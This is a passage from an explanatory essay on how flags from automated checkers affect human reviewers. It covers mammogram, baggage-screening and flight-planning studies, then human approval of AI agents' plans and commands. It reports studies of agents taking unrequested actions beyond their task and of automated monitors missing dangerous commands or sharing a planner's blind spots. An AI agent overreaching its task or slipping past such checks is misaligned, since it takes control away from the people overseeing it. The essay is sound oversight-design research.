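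The next messages were much blunter. One group read that the marks were accurate and should be used. The other read that the marks are often wrong and that people rely on them and fail to search properly, and was told, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When half of the mammograms had a tumour, the warned group missed fewer tumours on mammograms with a misplaced mark, but not on those without a mark. When only 10% had a tumour, the warning did not reduce misses. It reduced false alarms at both tumour rates.

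Even the one reduction in misses is weak evidence (p = 0.04). No group received a neutral message, so the warning may have reduced misses or the recommendation may have increased them. The warned volunteers also answered slightly faster on average (1.6 seconds against 1.7), so the warning apparently didn't make them search for longer. They still missed fewer tumours inside a box than elsewhere, so they did not manage to ignore the boxes.

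Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks on mammograms with a message beside the image, so nothing on the image could draw people's eyes to the wrong place. In four experiments, they varied the wording and whether unflagged mammograms also had a message. Overall, volunteers still missed more cancers when the software had not flagged the mammogram. This gap was larger, and volunteers missed more cancers in total, when unflagged mammograms had the message "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" than when they had no message. Volunteers did best when suspicious mammograms had the message "Cancer Present" and the others had none.

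These experiments had no condition without software, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from missing flags doing harm and how much from correct flags helping. But they are a good reason not to add an explicit all-clear, such as a green tick on every item the software passes.

Telling reviewers how accurate the software is, so that they can adjust their trust in it, had no effect on misses in one test. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes the test, which Kunar, Montana and Watson ran with more than 600 people. The software was right on 33%, 66% or 83% of the mammograms, and the researchers told only some participants which figure applied. Disclosure increased false alarms at the two lower levels of accuracy and made people worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

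The reported miss rates combine marked and unmarked tumours, so they could hide opposite effects of disclosure on the two. Participants may also have been given the wrong statistic. Someone deciding how carefully to search an unflagged item needs to know how likely it is to contain a problem, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. If problems are rare, even software that never flags anything is right nearly all the time.

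### Planted errors

Airports use a method called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message explains that it was a test. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reports the miss.

The method makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback that real work seldom provides. Both are likely to help. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and in 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that most attempts to correct this failed. However, people missed fewer rare targets after short practice sessions with frequent targets and feedback on every answer.

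Those experiments had no flags, but Kunar's 2017 experiments used boxes to flag parts of mammograms. Volunteers looking for one familiar tumour missed far fewer tumours on unboxed mammograms when tumours were common. How common the masses were made little difference when there were eight kinds to find. Planted errors might therefore protect unflagged items when reviewers miss errors because they don't search enough, but do little when the errors are hard to recognise.

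An organisation can also use planted errors to measure how much flags reduce detection during ordinary work, because it knows where those errors are. If a reviewer finds 70 of 100 planted errors that have no flag, the detection rate for such errors is probably between 60% and 78%. If the software also hides its flags on a random half of the test cases, the difference in detection rate between the halves estimates the reduction.

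The planted errors have to resemble the ones the software misses. A screener who reliably spots standard images of guns may still overlook an unfamiliar device, and someone who has seen the same test images for years may recognise them as tests. Airports' records show how often screeners find the planted items, but not whether screeners also find more real ones, since nobody knows how many real ones got through. If the software flags most of the planted errors, reviewers may learn from the tests to depend on it.

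### The price in time, false alarms and compliance

A second look takes time. In Kunar's experiment, the first answer took an average of 1.25 seconds, and the answer after the boxes appeared took another 0.52 seconds, or about 40% more. On-request flags added 1.35 seconds to a 12-second search in Du-Crow's experiment, though that difference was not clearly significant. Planting errors can add more work. If 1% of cases have a real problem, a team that wants problems in 10% of cases has to add about 100 test cases for every 1,000 real ones. Someone also has to make sure every planted error is removed, which matters a great deal if the error is a wrong dose in a real prescription.

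The blunt warning reduced false alarms, but some other measures increase them. In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues had the on-request display also show a suspicion score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. People took 1.9 seconds longer per image and raised at least a third more false alarms on images that scored above 7, without finding significantly more clusters. Frequent planted errors would probably increase false alarms too, since people report a target more readily when targets are common.

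People may not ask for flags that appear only on request. In another experiment, Kunar let volunteers choose, after their first answer, whether to see the boxes, and they chose to on only 34% of the mammograms. They raised fewer false alarms than with automatic boxes (17% against 30%) but missed more tumours (32% against 26%), mainly because they often didn't see the correct boxes. Kunar notes that Hupse's readers also made limited use of the on-request system. Drew's students may have asked more often, because they earned points for searching well.

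A reviewer who fully obeyed a warning to ignore the flags would also lose their benefit. Software can enforce a delay by hiding the flags until the reviewer records an answer, but it can't make the reviewer look carefully before answering. In the experiment where volunteers could choose, about 14% of all responses came within a fifth of a second, too soon for anyone to have searched the image.

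## Marking risky steps in AI-generated plans

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent lists its planned steps, other software may flag some of them as risky, and a person approves, edits or rejects the plan. The reviewer can still prevent harm because the steps have not happened yet, but has less to examine than someone reviewing a mammogram or a letter, which already exists.

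*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that lets users edit the agent's plan and asks for approval before any action that can't be undone. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can also present a plan for approval. It used to ask permission for many individual commands as well, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that software would review these for most individual and team subscribers. When the software blocks a risky command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic review mode.

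Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI safety, proposed a stricter division of labour in "The Open Agency Model" (2023). Some AI models propose plans, others evaluate them, people choose among them, and separate systems carry them out. A flagger belongs to the evaluation stage and is most useful when its mistakes differ from the planner's.

### What experiments have measured

No experiment seems to have compared how often people catch the same unflagged bad steps when other steps are flagged and when none are. Several experiments have measured parts of this.

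*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans that have no flags. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans. The others trusted, on average, 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, so their trust did not indicate a plan's quality.

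Some of that trust was reasonable, because the agent often completed the credit card task correctly despite its flawed plan. But the plan for a currency task put two transactions into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. The agent never completed the currency task for people who couldn't edit the plan, yet more than four in five of them trusted it.

Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to about 12%, but lowered it on an alarm-setting task from about 92% to 78%. Reviewers can evidently remove errors but also add them to good plans. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, so flaws in today's plans may be harder to spot.

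Some errors appeared only during execution. The plan for a trip to Japan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could approve or correct each action, the success rate on this task rose from about 5% to 22%.

#### Pilots and a computer's routes

A finished plan can also change what an expert checks. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy had 30 airline pilots reroute simulated flights around storms. Ten drew their own routes, ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain, and ten got such a route automatically.

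In one case, every route the pilots chose was acceptable, but the computer's route passed close to a storm. Of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's routes, 18 chose that route, compared with 2 of the 10 who drew their own. Six of those 10 left a wider margin around the storm. Drawing the route one leg at a time made them zoom in on the turn past the storm, where they considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map and decided it seemed fine.

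In another case, the computer suggested a poor route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the computer's route, as did three of those who could ask the computer and four of those who got its suggestion automatically. With such small groups, the differences could easily be due to chance.

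Nine of the ten pilots who automatically received the computer's suggestion still worked out at least one very different route in detail. Several rejected the alternative because of turbulence late in the flight and then fell back on the computer's route, without considering how the storms around that route might develop.

In a third case, working without suggestions was a disadvantage. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose a slower one, mostly because they hadn't looked at the winds. The experiment tested suggested routes, not flags, but it shows how a plan that looks complete can keep experts from asking questions they would otherwise have asked.

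#### Approval prompts

The largest experiment on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary request for permission was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on the same commands, and the published figures are enough to fill in this table:

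| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 5% of the errors that the software missed (6 of 116, second row), compared with 15% of the errors it flagged. They never saw the software's verdicts, so the 5% is a baseline detection rate for the errors this flagger would leave unflagged.

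If Anthropic had shown the verdicts as flags, and the flags had led people to miss all six of those commands, people would have missed an additional 0.6% of all the dangerous commands. The flags could have helped far more than that, because people had approved 800 commands that the software would have flagged. When people review prompts like these without flags, they catch so few dangerous commands that adding flags could hardly lower the number.

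Anthropic sells the product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might catch more. Tiredness or habit also seems to matter, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference.

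People may review plans more carefully than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, though a rejection may just mean that the user wanted something else. If people catch more errors in plans by themselves, flags on plans could do more harm by drawing their attention away from unflagged errors.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested prompts that appear only for selected actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a travel day. Seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

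One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions, and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For another group, a language model let 8 actions through and people decided on the other 10, which included all 7 unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that asking people about fewer actions helped. The approval prompts had the same neutral wording in both groups, so people may not have read them as warnings. Some may also have welcomed the extra actions, since more than 80% in each group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

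The experiment shows that people may approve nearly half of the questionable actions that are correctly flagged. It could not test whether people miss unrequested actions that go unflagged, because the model flagged all seven.

A third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Setting a rule may make people feel they have already dealt with the risk, as answering an assistant's questions seemed to do in the study by Zheng and colleagues. However, some participants joined this group after random assignment had ended.

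In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. People readily identified the agent's code as faulty when it visibly failed a check, but they often missed defects in code that passed the checks, while feeling confident. The passed checks may have reassured them, but the study did not have people review the same defects without check results.

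### A plan with one correct flag

Suppose that an online shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database, and the agent proposes this plan:

| Step | Flag |
|---|---|
| 1. Create tables in the new database | |
| 2. Copy all customer records to the new database | |
| 3. Check that both databases have the same number of customers | |
| 4. Switch the website to the new database | |
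| 5. Delete the old database | Cannot be undone |
| 6. Email a summary to the team | |

The flag is correct because step 5 is the most dangerous. The reviewer looks at it, confirms that the shop wants to get rid of the old database, and approves the plan.

The plan has two other problems. No step checks that the shop has a backup it can restore, and the website keeps running while the agent works. If a customer changes their address between steps 2 and 4, the new address is only in the old database. The number of customers still matches, so step 3 passes, and step 5 then deletes the only record of the change.

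An experienced reviewer might see the flag on the deletion and immediately ask about backups. Another might check only that step 5 names the right database. No experiment has tested which reaction is more common, so we can't assume that a flag near a problem helps people find it, or that it distracts them from it.

#### Steps that are missing

An omitted step leaves no text to highlight, but software could still report the missing backup check by applying a rule such as "before any deletion, restore a backup and test it". The flag on step 5 could then read "No earlier step tests a backup" instead of "Cannot be undone". But this works only for omissions that the rule writers anticipated or that a model identifies when it processes the plan.

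Omissions also make the harm from flags harder to measure. Researchers need to record whether the reviewer named the missing check, not just whether they looked at step 5 or rejected the plan.

#### Steps that are harmful together

Copying the records and switching the website are each harmless. The address is lost because of the gap between those two steps, followed by the deletion. A flagger that judges each step separately can't detect this. Yan built a classifier of this type. It labels each tool from its general description and ignores the details of the request, so it would give the same label to deleting a temporary test database and deleting the customer records.

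A plan with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps. The six steps above form 15 pairs, 20 steps would form 190, and 50 would form 1,225. The steps in most pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged steps won't notice the pairs whose steps are related.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failures of multi-agent systems and found that faults tended to enter early, often before the step that human labellers had called decisive. In most of the failed runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but nothing acted on it. In the database example, the deletion looks like the decisive step, but the mistake was copying the records while customers could still change them.

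### When planner and flagger make the same mistakes

Developers may use the same language model to write a plan and to look for risks in it. If the plan omits the backup check because it is based on the assumption that backups work, the model's review may be based on the same assumption. Separate instructions can change how the model reviews the plan, but they don't supply information it lacks.

The flight-planning software, for example, searched for a route without turbulence or rain. The route through the Texas storms passed that test because the forecast put the storms elsewhere. A flagger that checked the route against the same forecast would have passed it too. Unlike the software, the pilots had experience of how quickly such storms change.

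Developers can miss this problem if they measure a flagger's sensitivity on another system's errors. A flagger that catches 80% of other planners' bad steps might catch only 40% of its own model's. As in the earlier example with 1,000 steps, an unflagged step would then be nearly three times as likely to be bad as the tests suggested. The reviewer would also see slightly fewer flags and might conclude that the plans are unusually good.

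Choosing flags by a model's own uncertainty has a similar weakness. SpanUQ, which Zhang and colleagues train separately for each language model, is likely to miss errors that the model makes consistently. A planner that always omits backups would likewise show little uncertainty about its plan.

Drexler's separation of roles should help if the evaluating models differ from the planner in training or information. A different company's model may still have learned the same tendencies from similar text. A check against the outside world is more independent. For example, a program can test last night's backup by trying to restore it, and the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

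### Protecting the unflagged steps

The designs below might reduce the harm from flags on plans. None of them has direct evidence from an experiment with flagged plans.

#### Unaided review first

The software could hide its flags until the reviewer has read the plan and recorded a decision. Researchers have tested this elsewhere, mainly on mammograms, where it helped when marks were misplaced but not when they were missing.

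Before even seeing the plan, the reviewer could list what it must include, such as a tested backup, a time when the website is offline and a way to undo the switch. The flight-planning experiment gives some support for this, because pilots who built their own routes thought more about what could go wrong. But those pilots weren't reviewing plans, so the benefit for reviewers is only inferred. Making the list also takes time, and a shop owner who knows little about databases may not think to include a backup.

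#### Questions about the whole plan

An interface could prompt reviewers to consider what must be true before the agent deletes anything, what might change between the copy and the switch, and how to recover if step 4 fails. These questions direct attention to missing steps and risky combinations of steps, which flags on single steps cover poorly. Their benefit for flagged plans is only inferred. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a related design, in which people review connected actions as a group instead of approving each one separately.

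Questions can become another routine for reviewers to click through, especially when they are as easy to say yes to as "Have you considered backups?" To answer "When did someone last restore a backup, and where is the record?", reviewers need a fact that they can't get from the plan, so a plausible plan is less likely to reassure them by itself.

#### A visible list of what the software did not check

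In the example, the interface could display "Not checked: whether a backup can be restored; whether customers can change records during the copy". Researchers have tested something similar on finished tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people who judged an agent's work. In one study, participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This is weak evidence because the tasks differed between the two displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

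The last study tested a new interface built around the list of assumptions. People found errors faster than with the standard display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Such a list may look complete even when it omits the assumption that matters.

A list of what the software did not check differs from a list of what the agent assumed, so its effect on unflagged steps is only inferred. Unlike the "Cancer Absent" messages in the mammogram experiments, it should at least not imply that everything else is safe.

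### How many unflagged steps to check

The random checks used in legal discovery would work the same way for unflagged steps, although there seems to be no published test of them on flagged plans. They would estimate the error rate and also give the reviewer a reason to look at steps the software passed.

Suppose a share p of the unflagged steps are bad. The chance that n randomly chosen steps include no bad ones is

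(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of finding nothing wrong in 299 steps is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. This is the basis of the rule of three: a team that checks about 300 steps and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged steps are bad. Smaller samples leave much more room for error:

| Unflagged steps checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
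|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Few plans have 300 steps, so an organisation has to pool its checks across plans. Someone who checks all five unflagged steps in the database plan learns whether those five are sound, but almost nothing about how reliable the flagger is in general. An organisation that checks three unflagged steps in each plan would reach 300 after 100 plans. If one of those steps turned out to be bad, it would need 473 checks in total to support the same conclusion.

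Pooling makes sense only for plans that are alike in relevant ways. A hundred plans for booking travel provide little evidence about database migrations. When a company updates the planner or the flagger, it should start a new count, because the old one applies to a system it no longer uses.

Errors may also cluster, because one misunderstanding can affect several steps in the same plan. Three steps from one plan then provide less information than three from different plans. If the correlation between steps in a plan is 0.2, a sample with three steps per plan has to be about 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 times as large, so the team would need roughly 420 steps instead of 300. Checking one step in each of 300 plans avoids this increase.

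The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every bad step. If checkers catch only half of them, the team must check about 600 steps without finding an error to put the true error rate below 1%. This is a concern because people readily trusted flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. Checkers should test a step where possible, for example by running it on a copy of the database, and they shouldn't know whether the software flagged it.

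Even an error rate of 1% per step may be too high. If errors are independent, a plan with 20 unflagged steps has an 18% chance of including at least one bad one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Checking single steps also can't reveal a missing backup check or a harmful gap between two steps. To measure those problems, the team has to sample whole plans and look for anything the flags did not cover. The same formula applies, but n now counts plans. The team would have to review about 300 plans without finding such a problem to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of plans have one.
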